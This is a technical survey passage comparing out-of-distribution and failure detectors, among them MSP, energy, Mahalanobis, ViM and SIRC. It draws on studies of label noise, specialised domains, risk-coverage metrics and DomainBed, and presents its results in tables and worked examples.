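Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, made classifiers worse by training them on wrong labels. They trained 396 classifiers, using three architectures, 22 sets of clean or faulty labels, three random seeds and two stopping points. Some of the faulty labels came from crowd workers or shopping websites, and the rest were artificial. The researchers ran 20 detectors on each classifier against seven sets of unfamiliar images. The median AUROC fell by more than five points when only 9% of CIFAR-10's labels were wrong.

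MSP depended on the classifier's accuracy more closely than any other detector did. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues explain this by splitting the familiar images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. Since AUROC is an average over familiar images, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for the two groups, with weights a and 1 − a, where a is the accuracy.

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct vs. OOD) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect vs. OOD)

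Across their classifiers, MSP's median AUROC for telling misclassified familiar images from unfamiliar ones was about 50%, which is chance level. If MSP's AUROC is 95% for correctly classified images and 50% for misclassified ones, its overall AUROC is 92.8% with a classifier that is 95% accurate and 77% with one that is 60% accurate. The overall AUROC rises with accuracy even though the detector is no better at separating either group from unfamiliar images.

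This gives another reason for the correlation in open-set recognition. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say that researchers overlook this problem when they claim to improve detection simply by improving the classifier. The improvement is still useful, since fewer familiar images look unfamiliar to a classifier that makes fewer mistakes. But an MSP-based test partly measures the classifier's error rate.

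The problem was less severe for the original ResNet-50 in the study by Krumpl and colleagues. All 21 detectors, including MSP, distinguished images the network misclassified from unfamiliar images better than chance.

Detectors based on feature distances handled wrong labels best. The table gives AUROC with real labelling errors, using the best classifier for each combination of detector and labels. Clothing1M contains product photographs from shopping websites. The Gram detector compares correlations between features at several layers with the ranges seen in training.

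| Detector | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 9% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M, clean | Clothing1M, 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 91.3% | 85.2% | 82.5% | 77.6% | 66.0% |
| Maximum logit | 91.3% | 84.8% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 72.8% |
| KNN | 93.6% | 90.1% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 85.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 96.1% | 87.9% | 86.7% | 87.1% | 91.0% |
| Gram | 94.5% | 89.5% | 88.6% | 91.0% | 89.1% |

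Over all the label sets, MSP ranked 17th of the 20 detectors and Gram ranked first, nearly the reverse of their positions in OpenOOD 1.5, where Gram scored below MSP in every column. The test images are probably part of the reason. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues chose mostly distant subjects, such as digits, textures, food and satellite photographs, to avoid overlap with any of the training sets, and feature distances tend to do well on these. The table also favors detectors that need a particular architecture, because it uses each detector's best classifier. Gram did well on a ResNet-18 but often did worse than chance on the other two architectures.

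Detection depended on the kind of labelling error as well as the amount. At the same error rate, random errors usually hurt detection more than human errors did, although accuracy was about the same. People tend to mislabel ambiguous images, so a network can learn to be unsure about those and stay confident about the rest. Random errors affect every kind of image and lower the network's confidence on all of them.

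Temperature scaling, which performed consistently in OpenOOD 1.5, also became unreliable. When the training data contained wrong labels, it did worse than MSP if the temperature was chosen in the usual way, by fitting the probabilities to labelled validation images.

In a harder test, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues trained ResNet-50s, already pre-trained on ImageNet, on half the classes in bird and aircraft image datasets and used the other half as unfamiliar images. All 20 detectors were poor at telling misclassified familiar images from images of the new species and aircraft models. Adding wrong labels moved the AUROC for this comparison and the overall AUROC closer to 50%.

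### AugMix and transformers

Better training doesn't always narrow the gap between MSP and specialised methods. In OpenOOD 1.5, training the ImageNet ResNet-50 with AugMix raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.47 points for MSP and by 3.99 for ASH, so ASH's lead grew from 2.2 points to 4.7. In open-set recognition, by contrast, improved training had nearly eliminated the specialised method's lead.

In the same results, changing the score from MSP to ASH on the ordinary ResNet-50 gained 2.15 points, while keeping MSP and changing the training gained 1.47, about two thirds as much. A paper that tested ASH on an AugMix classifier but took its MSP result from an ordinary one would report a gain of 6.1 points, nearly a quarter of it from the training.

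A method's lead over MSP can disappear when the architecture changes. ReAct and ASH had the largest gains over MSP on far-OOD images with the ResNet-50, but both did worse than MSP when Zhang and colleagues ran them on a vision transformer. NINCO's tests on 26 classifiers gave a similar result for ReAct.

A likely reason is that both methods assume the activations of a convolutional network. A ResNet-50 ends in ReLU units, so its features are never negative, and a small value means a feature is nearly absent. If a class logit is the sum of features with values 3, 2, 0.1 and 0, removing the two smallest barely changes it. A transformer's final features can be negative, and a strongly negative value may be evidence against a class. If the values are 3, 2, −4 and −1, removing the two smallest to reduce noise raises the logit from 0 to 5, because it removes evidence that would have kept the score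 low.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2026) also finds that the best detector depends on the network. The researchers compared a VGG-13, an older convolutional network trained from scratch, with a pre-trained vision transformer fine-tuned on the same data. The training sets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They ranked the detectors in each experiment and used statistical tests to find which were indistinguishable from the best.

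On the convolutional network, the energy score, the maximum logit and NNGuide, which uses nearby training images, were usually in the top group for near-OOD images. Detectors that use the arrangement of the features did better on more distant images. One of these was CTM, which measures the angle between an image's features and those typical of a class. On the transformer, the most consistent detectors were GradNorm and KPCA, a reconstruction method that flags images whose features don't fit the main patterns of variation in the training data. In OpenOOD's tests with convolutional networks, however, GradNorm was often worse than MSP.

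The researchers attribute the difference to how tightly the features cluster. In the convolutional networks, the images of each class were close to their class mean and the means were well spread out, so the angle to the nearest mean was a good test of familiarity. The transformer kept more of the structure from its pre-training, so its class means summarized the familiar images less well. The researchers conclude that the learned features matter more than how sophisticated the score is.

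However, the two networks differ in both architecture and pre-training, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Testing a convolutional network with the same pre-training, or a transformer without it, would separate the two explanations.

### Outlier exposure on larger benchmarks

Outlier exposure needs training images that represent everything unfamiliar, and these are harder to find when there are more known classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* compares it with other methods on small and large benchmarks. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was tested on six common sets of unfamiliar images, outlier exposure scored almost perfectly. It also had the best results on small open-set benchmarks.

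The larger tests use ImageNet categories outside the usual thousand to test new classes, and corrupted or restyled ImageNet pictures to test changes in appearance. Outlier exposure struggled on these tests, while the maximum logit still did well. The researchers measured distances between images in feature space and found that, on the small benchmarks, the training outliers overlapped with the unfamiliar test images. They attribute much of outlier exposure's success on those benchmarks to this overlap. They also found it hard to collect outliers that cover the range of changes possible in a large dataset.

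This agrees with OpenOOD 1.5, where outlier exposure helped much less on ImageNet-200 than on CIFAR-10. The method may still be suitable when a system's operators know roughly what unfamiliar inputs to expect, since they can choose similar outliers.

The maximum logit was more reliable because it needs no assumption about the unfamiliar images. The researchers found that familiar images had longer feature vectors than unfamiliar ones, and that scores sensitive to this length, including the maximum logit and the energy score, did best overall. However, the new-class test is not completely clean, because it comes from the same benchmark as SSB-hard, in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects.

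### CLIP and the return of MSP

Some newer detectors for foundation models, which are trained on very large and general datasets, use nearly the same formula as MSP. OpenAI's CLIP was trained on pairs of images and captions to turn both into vectors, so that the vectors for an image and a matching description point in similar directions. To use it as a classifier, one writes a description for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one whose vector is closest to the image's.

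Ming, Cai and colleagues proposed maximum concept matching (MCM) in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (2022). MCM uses this classifier to detect unfamiliar images. If s_i is the cosine similarity between the image and the description of class i, and τ is a temperature, the score is as follows.

MCM = max over classes i of exp(s_i / τ) / [exp(s_1 / τ) + … + exp(s_K / τ)]

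This method is MSP with cosine similarities as the logits. It differs only in the classifier, whose weights for each class come from a description of the class instead of labelled training images.

Suppose there are three classes and an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20 to them. At τ = 1, its MCM score is 35.6%, while an image with a similarity of 0.20 to every class scores 33.3%. The first image therefore ranks as slightly more familiar.

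When MCM outperforms MSP applied to an ImageNet ResNet-50, the gain therefore comes from CLIP's network and training data, not from a better way of scoring its output. "Unfamiliar" also has a different meaning here. CLIP may have been trained on many pictures of an object that isn't on the list of classes, and may be able to recognize it, so MCM tests whether the image matches a class on the list.

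### Specialised images

CIFAR and ImageNet contain many kinds of scenes and objects, whereas a deployed system may receive only tissue slides or satellite photographs. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on eight single-domain datasets: two of tissue images and one each of satellite views, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. For each dataset, they trained on about two thirds of the classes and used the rest as unfamiliar images from the same domain. They also tested the detectors on images from other domains, including digits, textures, scenes and chest X-rays.

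They argue that specialised training discards information that a detector needs. All the tissue slides in a collection have similar colours and textures, so the classifier can discard that information and still tell one tissue from another. A photograph of a street could then have features much like those of a slide. In one collection with six training classes, the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 varied in only about five effectively independent directions.

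If two images differ only in feature directions that the last layer's weights ignore, they get the same logits, so neither MSP nor any other logit-based score can separate them. Distances between features can't separate them either if the earlier layers have completely removed the difference.

Yang, Kar and colleagues propose teacher-guided training as a remedy. The teacher is DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels on a large image collection. They strip its features of the directions that separate the training classes, and train the ResNet-50 to predict the remainder while it learns to classify. The finished classifier runs without the teacher. The table compares ordinary and teacher-guided training, with results averaged over the eight collections. As in OpenOOD 1.5, FPR95 treats unfamiliar images as positive.

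| Detector | Other domains, FPR95 | Held-out classes, FPR95 | Held-out classes, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.31% → 42.18% | 73.01% → 66.72% | 73.02% → 76.62% |
| Energy score | 52.69% → 41.73% | 73.92% → 67.48% | 72.88% → 76.98% |
| KNN | 34.98% → 22.71% | 70.28% → 68.39% | 72.18% → 72.93% |
| ViM | 26.43% → 15.65% | 70.12% → 60.68% | 73.70% → 78.03% |
| Mahalanobis | 25.55% → 13.94% | 70.12% → 59.07% | 72.35% → 77.57% |

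With ordinary training, the Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged half as many familiar images as MSP when the unfamiliar images came from another domain. The features must therefore have kept some of the information missing from the logits. On held-out classes, the Mahalanobis detector's lead over MSP almost disappeared. MSP had a higher AUROC than six of the seven other detectors in the study, and ViM beat it by 0.7 points. Changing the training improved MSP by 3.6 points on the same images.

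The results for DINOv2 show that detecting a new domain and detecting a new class require different information. With the original DINOv2 features, the Mahalanobis detector had an FPR95 of 1.09% on other domains and 81.21% on held-out classes. After Yang, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 to classify each collection, the first figure rose to 22.30% and the second fell to 68.30%. Fine-tuning gave the features more information about the classes but made them much less useful for recognising images from other domains. MSP on the fine-tuned model was no better than on the ResNet-50.

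The researchers who reported these gains also invented the training method, so their results need the same caution as those in other papers that propose something new. Even their best average FPR95 on held-out classes was 59%, and they describe detecting such classes as largely unsolved.

Plankton monitoring offers a more practical test, because the camera regularly records things that the classifier doesn't know. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, used images from Daya Bay in China, where blooms of some species can block the cooling system of a nuclear power plant. They trained on 54 categories and held out 26 others as near-OOD. The remaining OOD images were 12 categories of bubbles, fragments and particles, plus standard test images such as digits and scenes. The table gives the AUROC of six of the 22 detectors they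 tested.

| Detector | Other plankton | Bubbles and particles | Standard test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.41% | 93.54% | 87.58% |
| Energy score | 94.73% | 87.53% | 94.05% |
| ReAct | 93.72% | 92.55% | 83.77% |
| ASH | 91.86% | 91.89% | 74.20% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.40% | 96.67% | 99.98% |
| ViM | 96.26% | 97.57% | 99.97% |

MSP was worst at detecting the images that were supposed to be easiest, such as digits and street scenes, and better at detecting unknown plankton species. This fits the theory that a specialised classifier loses the features that mark its domain. ViM's lead of 12 points on the standard images is a poor guide to its value at sea, where handwritten digits are not expected to appear. Its leads of four points on bubbles and particles and nearly two points on other plankton are more relevant.

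ReAct and ASH scored below MSP in every column. Han and colleagues tried nine networks and report each detector's results on the network where it did best, so a badly matched network doesn't explain the lower scores. They used the test images to pick the network, so all the results are somewhat optimistic.

Medical images are another exception. *A Systematic Analysis* describes OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of 14 medical datasets on which detectors based on features generally beat those based on probabilities. ViM performed inconsistently on this benchmark, despite its success on ordinary photographs and plankton.

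### Text classifiers

The text experiments of 2017 used small networks and linear classifiers. Later work has mostly used transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text and then fine-tuned for a task. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) tested such models on requests to a virtual assistant. The classifier must identify what the user wants, such as to check a bank balance, and the detector must flag requests the assistant can't handle.

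On all three of their datasets, the Mahalanobis distance on the features of a fine-tuned transformer beat the other methods, including MSP, by one to five points of AUROC. They found that fine-tuning gathered the known requests into compact groups, away from the unknown ones. The same detector scored below MSP throughout OpenOOD's main image tests, so how it compares with MSP on text requests doesn't reliably predict how it compares on images, or the reverse.

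Later studies found that the type of change also matters for text. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) compared a classifier's confidence with a language model's estimate of how probable the text is. Across 14 pairs of datasets, the language model was better at detecting a change of style or source, and the classifier's confidence was better at detecting new classes. This makes sense because a request for an unknown service can use ordinary words, while a film review in an unusual style can still be clearly positive.

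In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023), Uppaal, Hu and Li tested pre-trained language models without fine-tuning. When the unfamiliar text came from a different domain, distances between the models' features detected it almost perfectly, and better than after fine-tuning. This resembles the DINOv2 result on images, where features never trained to separate the known classes were excellent at detecting a change of domain.

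## Studies that score detectors by the errors they prevent

Most benchmarks for OOD detection score a detector on how well it ranks ID images above OOD ones, whether or not the classifier labels the ID images correctly. But someone who relies on a classifier usually wants to know whether to trust its answer. The answer is always wrong for an image of an unknown class, and it can also be wrong for an image of a known class. Failure detection means finding both kinds of error.

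### Two detectors that disagree

Suppose a classifier receives ten images. Five are familiar and get the right label, two are familiar and get the wrong label, and three are OOD. Detectors A and B each rank the images from most to least trustworthy, and the system accepts them in that order. For each detector, the table shows the image accepted at each step and the error rate among all images accepted so far.

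| Images accepted | Added by A | Error rate, A | Added by B | Error rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0% | Correct | 0% |
| 2 | Wrong ID | 50% | Correct | 0% |
| 3 | Correct | 33% | Correct | 0% |
| 4 | Correct | 25% | Correct | 0% |
| 5 | Wrong ID | 40% | Correct | 0% |
| 6 | Correct | 33% | OOD | 17% |
| 7 | Correct | 29% | Wrong ID | 29% |
| 8 | OOD | 38% | OOD | 38% |
| 9 | OOD | 44% | Wrong ID | 44% |
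| 10 | OOD | 50% | OOD | 50% |

Detector A ranks every in-distribution (ID) image above every OOD one, so its AUROC for OOD detection is 100%. Detector B ranks the ID image higher in 18 of the 21 ID-OOD pairs, so its AUROC is 86%. But if the system accepts the half of the images that each detector ranks highest, A lets through two wrong answers and B lets through none.

The two error columns, plotted against the share of images accepted, are the detectors' risk-coverage curves.

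coverage = accepted inputs / all inputs

risk = accepted inputs with a wrong answer / accepted inputs

*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines risk more generally as the average loss over accepted inputs, so that some mistakes can count more than others. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. The AURC is 34.2% for A and 17.7% for B. No detector could get below 17.7% on these ten images, because half of the answers are wrong and B already ranks all the wrong ones last.

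### Errors and OOD images together

Real detectors show the same conflict. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained ResNet-50s on 200 ImageNet classes and set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the correctly classified images. They measured how many misclassified images and how many OOD images each detector accepted at that threshold. The table averages the OOD results over nine test sets. SIRC is their method.

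| Detector | Misclassified images accepted | OOD images accepted | AUROC, correct ID vs. OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.13% | 43.25% | 91.00% |
| Energy score | 69.79% | 35.32% | 92.06% |
| ViM | 78.13% | 38.14% | 92.34% |
| GradNorm | 87.88% | 44.41% | 85.22% |
| SIRC (MSP with ViM's remainder) | 52.10% | 34.98% | 92.56% |

The energy score accepted 8 percentage points fewer of the OOD images than MSP did, but 18 points more of the misclassified familiar ones. The classifier got 19% of familiar images wrong, so MSP lets through fewer wrong answers when less than about 30% of the images are OOD, and the energy score lets through fewer when the share is higher. Among 900 familiar images and 100 OOD ones, the classifier would misclassify about 171 of the familiar images, and by the rates in the table MSP would accept 132 wrong answers and the energy score 155. With 500 of each, MSP would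 accept 266 and the energy score 243.

Xia and Bouganis also varied the share of OOD images and the relative weight of the two kinds of error. MSP did best when errors on known classes dominated. The energy score and ViM were worse than MSP at most settings, and at every setting when the OOD images resembled the known classes. They beat MSP clearly only when OOD images were common and very different from the known classes, such as noise or colonoscopy frames.

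Their explanation is that a classifier learns to approximate the probability of each class given the image, so its softmax output should be the best guide to whether the predicted label is right. Scores that move away from the softmax lose some of that information. With iNaturalist as the OOD set, the energy score outperformed MSP in the usual test of separating all familiar images from OOD ones, but it was no better at separating correctly classified images from OOD ones. Its advantage came from giving higher scores to misclassified familiar images, which improves results on an OOD benchmark but is not what a user would want.

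SIRC keeps the softmax score and lowers it when a second score, s, is unusually low.

SIRC = −(1 − MSP) · [1 + exp(−b(s − a))]

The version in the table uses the negative length of ViM's remainder as s, so s is low for images with unusual features. Xia and Bouganis set a to three standard deviations below the average s of the training images and b to one divided by the standard deviation, so the method needs no OOD images for tuning. An image with an MSP of 0.90 scores −0.105 if its s is average, −0.20 if its s is three standard deviations below average, and −0.84 if its s is five below. An image with average s and an MSP of 0.20 also scores about −0.84.

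For most images, s is near its average and SIRC ranks them almost as MSP does, so it accepts no more misclassified images than MSP does. This also limits the harm when s is useless. On the colonoscopy frames, ViM's remainder alone did worse than chance. Adding it to the energy score, as ViM does, raised the share of frames accepted from 14% to 45%, while adding it to softmax entropy through SIRC raised the share only from 17.6% to 18.1%. A weakness of SIRC's formula is that an image with an MSP of exactly 1 gets the highest possible score, 0, however unusual its features are.

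### Twelve tests with known classes and eleven with new ones

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared methods from OOD detection, misclassification detection, selective classification and uncertainty estimation, four fields whose methods had rarely been tested against each other. They argue that researchers in all four fields claim to prevent silent errors but use tests that measure only part of that goal. In OOD detection, the test labels are based on which dataset an image came from, so a detector gets credit for accepting an in-distribution image that the classifier has mislabelled.

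Jaeger and colleagues trained classifiers on six datasets, which were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, wildlife photographs from automatic cameras (iWildCam), tissue slides (CAMELYON) and ImageNet pictures grouped into broad classes (BREEDS). They tested on ordinary test images, on 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, and on new varieties of a known class, such as a breed of ape absent from training. They also tested on new classes, which ranged from held-out digits or animals to entirely different datasets. They scored every test by AURC. In the tests with new classes, they left out misclassified images from familiar classes so that those errors wouldn't obscure the effect of the new classes.

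They ran most detectors on a small convolutional network and on a vision transformer pre-trained on ImageNet. The table gives some of the transformer results, with AURC multiplied by 1,000.

| Test | MSP | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ordinary images | 86.1 | 111 | 188 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary images | 14.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 69.0 | 79.0 | 83.4 |
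| BREEDS, new varieties of known classes | 105 | 120 | 159 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 238 | 226 | 219 |
| SVHN, with held-out digits as new classes | 147 | 146 | 124 |
| SVHN, with CIFAR-100 as new classes | 53.2 | 52.0 | 49.2 |

In the full transformer results, MSP had a lower AURC than the Mahalanobis detector on all 12 tests that contained only known classes. The Mahalanobis detector had the lower AURC on at least seven of the 11 tests with new classes. AURC values aren't comparable across tests, because the share of wrong answers differs and determines the lowest AURC a detector can reach on each test.

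ConfidNet, Deep Gamblers and a method by DeVries and Taylor train the network to estimate its own reliability. On ordinary iWildCam images with the convolutional network, all three did worse than MSP, which had an AURC of 62.3 (lower is better). ConfidNet had 143, Deep Gamblers 101, and DeVries and Taylor's method 95.8. ConfidNet did beat MSP on tissue slides, with 5.0 against 10.1 on ordinary slides and 132 against 143 on shifted ones.

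Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no published method beat MSP across a realistic range of failures, and call a softmax baseline the best overall. This is a claim about consistency, since MSP often lost when new classes appeared. "Softmax baseline" covers both plain MSP and a score that averages the probabilities from 50 runs with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Averaging improved the convolutional network's AURC on iWildCam from 62.3 to 52.6, but worsened the transformer's AURC on shifted tissue slides from 62.5 to 304.

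### What AURC rewards

AURC depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the ranking, which matters when a method changes the classifier. ConfidNet ranked correct predictions above wrong ones better than MSP with dropout did on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, as its inventors had reported. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, so there were fewer errors to catch. On CIFAR-100, MSP with dropout had an AURC of 67.0 and ConfidNet had 72.7 (lower is better). AUROC measures only the ranking, so a comparison by AUROC alone would have favoured ConfidNet even though it made more silent errors.

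*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes the metric, arguing that selective risk is unsuitable for averaging over thresholds and that counting every error equally is inappropriate for many applications. The averaging has an odd effect in the ten-image example. A wrong answer ranked first counts at every level of coverage and adds 29 percentage points to the AURC, while one ranked last adds one point. This weighting suits a system that accepts only its most confident predictions, but not one that accepts nearly all of them.

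Excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking from a detector's AURC. It was meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but *Overcoming Common Flaws* reports that several studies have shown it doesn't fully do so. A different metric could reorder detectors with similar AURCs, but probably not detectors as far apart as MSP and Mahalanobis on iWildCam, where one AURC is more than twice the other.

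### Rounding errors that penalise MSP

Jaeger and colleagues also found a numerical fault in the usual way of computing MSP. Computers commonly store numbers in 32 bits, which can't represent a value between about 0.99999994 and 1. If the largest logit exceeds the others by more than about 17, the top probability rounds to exactly 1. MSP can't rank these images against each other because they all get the same score.

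Low numerical precision hurts MSP most when the classifier is very confident. With the transformer trained on CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct predictions from wrong ones with an AUROC of 85.9% in 32-bit arithmetic and 94.9% in 64-bit. On BREEDS the figures were 88.9% and 94.4%. The convolutional network's AUROC hardly changed. Scores computed directly from the logits don't have this problem, so a new detector could beat MSP by several points on a transformer only because MSP was computed in 32-bit arithmetic. Jaeger and colleagues warn that this may affect published OOD results too. They recommend 64-bit arithmetic or temperature scaling before the softmax.

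### OOD relative to a classifier

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, propose redefining what a detector should reject. They give each input x with true class y a label z that depends on f(x), the answer of the classifier in use.

z = +1 (accept) if f(x) = y, and z = −1 (reject) if f(x) ≠ y

Images of unknown classes always get −1. A blurred dog gets +1 from a robust classifier that still recognises it, and −1 from a weaker one that doesn't. This gives an answer to the dispute over whether to flag changes in appearance, which is to flag only the restyled images that the classifier gets wrong. Accepting or rejecting all of them would be right only if the classifier got them all right or all wrong, and real classifiers get some right and some wrong.

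The definition also changes the threshold. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 familiar images right. The usual rule is to accept 95% of all familiar images, so the detector accepts 950, including at least 150 wrong answers, along with any OOD images that score as high as those. If the rule is instead to accept 95% of the correct answers, the detector needs to accept only 760 images and could reject every error. MSP benefits from this change because it tends to give misclassified images low scores.

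Averly and Chao tested MSP, the energy score, the maximum logit, ViM and GradNorm with a range of ImageNet classifiers. No detector was best at finding all three kinds of failure: new classes, misclassified ordinary images and misclassified images with a changed appearance. MSP did well on both kinds of misclassified image, often beating the newer detectors. More robust classifiers made fewer errors on restyled images, and the errors they did make were easier to detect.

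A drawback of this definition is that the right answers for a test depend on the classifier, so they change when the network is replaced. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) also objects that the framework reveals the problems of existing methods but offers no solution. The definition is also hard to satisfy. In the ImageNet-OOD tests, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that none of seven detectors could reject a large share of new classes without also rejecting many corrupted or restyled images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

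### The "wrong questions" argument

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more fundamental objection, that no change of score, test set or network size will make a classifier trained only on known classes a reliable OOD detector. Scores based on logits measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose, and scores based on features measure whether an image's features are far from those of the training images. Neither shows whether the image comes from a different distribution, and training does not require the network to learn the difference. For example, a network can learn to distinguish cars from trucks without learning features that distinguish trucks from dogs.

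A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks. Its confidence scores for these dogs had almost the same distribution as those for real trucks, so no MSP threshold could separate the two. A ResNet-18 trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 53.7% on the dogs. These networks were trained on only two or three classes, which makes the problem unusually severe.

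On ImageNet, Li and colleagues estimated how much information the features contain by training a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features, which a real detector couldn't do. This "oracle" still made errors on ImageNet-OOD, and its AUROC was more than five points short of perfect even with DINOv2's largest network. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible for any feature-based method. That claim is too strong, because a linear classifier has only flat boundaries, and a curved one might separate more of the images.

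Restricting the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions most useful for a given OOD set raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist. The network had therefore learnt useful features, and the difficulty was choosing among them without knowing what the unfamiliar images would look like.

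Logit-based scores can fail on familiar images that are ambiguous, for instance because they show objects from several classes. When only such images represented ImageNet, the scores separated them from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores can also fail by giving unfamiliar images high confidence. Averaged over 14 networks and three OOD sets, MSP accepted 66.5% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. On striped textures, all the logit-based scores performed close to chance, but this category includes the mislabelled zebra that Bitterwolf and colleagues found.

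### Remedies that Li and colleagues tested

Li and colleagues tested several remedies and found problems with each:

- ViM and a plain sum of the MSP and Mahalanobis scores did well on textures but didn't consistently beat their components elsewhere.
- Outlier exposure improved the detection of most new classes for a CIFAR-10 network, though not of MNIST digits. It also lowered accuracy on known classes in new styles or with corruptions by over 10%.
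- Adding an "unknown" class worked only for objects like its training examples. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class, recognised bottles and cans as unknown but not hamsters and mice.
- Bayesian methods measure how much plausible versions of the network disagree. With more training data these versions converge, so the disagreement shrinks even for unfamiliar images, and detection got worse.

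Modelling the familiar data directly does not help in principle either. Li and colleagues draw familiar numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD numbers from one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the familiar data is centred on 0, and using its density as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data badly, but its density falls from left to right across the data, so it ranks smaller numbers as more familiar and reaches 92.1%, the best possible result here. The true model does worse because it gives −2 and +2 the same score, although OOD numbers are almost never near −2. An ideal detector needs the ratio of the two densities, which depends on what the OOD data looks like.

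### Whether the argument counts against MSP as a failure detector

Li and colleagues tested only whether scores separate familiar inputs from OOD ones. They used MSP as an example because it is simple and "still highly competitive", so their criticism isn't a case for replacing MSP with the energy score or ViM. How far the criticism applies to failure detection depends on the kind of input.

It applies fully to an unfamiliar object that gets high confidence. Labelling a dog as a truck is an error under either definition, and the system will accept the label if the dog's MSP matches that of real trucks. The Mahalanobis detector did better on many of Jaeger and colleagues' new-class tests, which suggests that using features can help catch some of these cases, at least with a pre-trained transformer.

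For failure detection, low confidence on a familiar image is close to the right thing to measure, because a classifier that is unsure which label to choose is more often wrong. Xia and Bouganis point out that a detector doesn't need to tell misclassified familiar images from OOD ones if the system should reject both. For the ambiguous ImageNet pictures, rejecting the classifier's answer is correct if it names an object that isn't in the picture, but loses something useful if the object is there.

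An apparent detection failure can be a success when inputs differ from the training data in style or source. In one of Li and colleagues' language experiments, a model was trained on varied texts to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. MSP accepted 95.6% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset based on image captions. Li and colleagues count this as a failure to detect OOD text. But SNLI uses the same task and the same three labels, so accepting a pair is a mistake only if the model's answer is wrong.

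Estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, the goal Li and colleagues recommend, wouldn't be enough for failure detection either. With Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 and the same mix of 900 familiar and 100 OOD images as before, a perfect OOD detector that accepted every familiar image would let through all 171 errors on those images. MSP would let through 132 errors in total, but would also reject 5% of the correct answers. With 500 of each kind of image, the perfect detector would let through 95 errors and MSP 266.

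## Similar re-evaluations in other areas of machine learning

In at least three other areas of machine learning, researchers re-tested newer methods against simple baselines and found much smaller gains than earlier papers had reported. These areas are training classifiers to handle new kinds of image, detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, and reading information from a language model's internal activations. The gains shrank for different reasons, only some of which apply to MSP. The comparison with MSP is an interpretation of the results, not a finding of the studies.

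### DomainBed

In domain generalisation, a classifier trains on data from several sources, called domains, and must then recognise the same classes in a new one. With the PACS dataset, for example, it might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven kinds of object, then be tested on sketches of the same kinds. The aim is to label the unfamiliar images correctly instead of flagging them as out-of-distribution.

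The baseline is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which here means ordinary training on all the domains pooled together. Specialised algorithms add to this training. CORAL, for example, penalises differences between the training domains in the mean and covariance of the network's features, in the hope that the resulting features will also work in a new domain.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a shared testbed, DomainBed, and compared ERM with 13 specialised algorithms on seven datasets. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for every algorithm and test domain, and repeated the study three times with new random choices, which required training 58,000 models.

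They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. One uses held-out images from the training domains, and another leaves out one training domain at a time. The third, the "oracle" method, uses images from the test domain, and they don't consider it valid for benchmarking.

| Settings chosen on | ERM accuracy | CORAL accuracy | Algorithms ahead of ERM, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the training domains | 66.6% | 67.5% | 4 |
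| A left-out training domain | 63.2% | 65.0% | 6 |
| The test domain (oracle) | 68.7% | 69.2% | 2 |

CORAL had the highest average each time. Its lead over ERM in the middle row is 1.8 points, although Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point. They report that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant.

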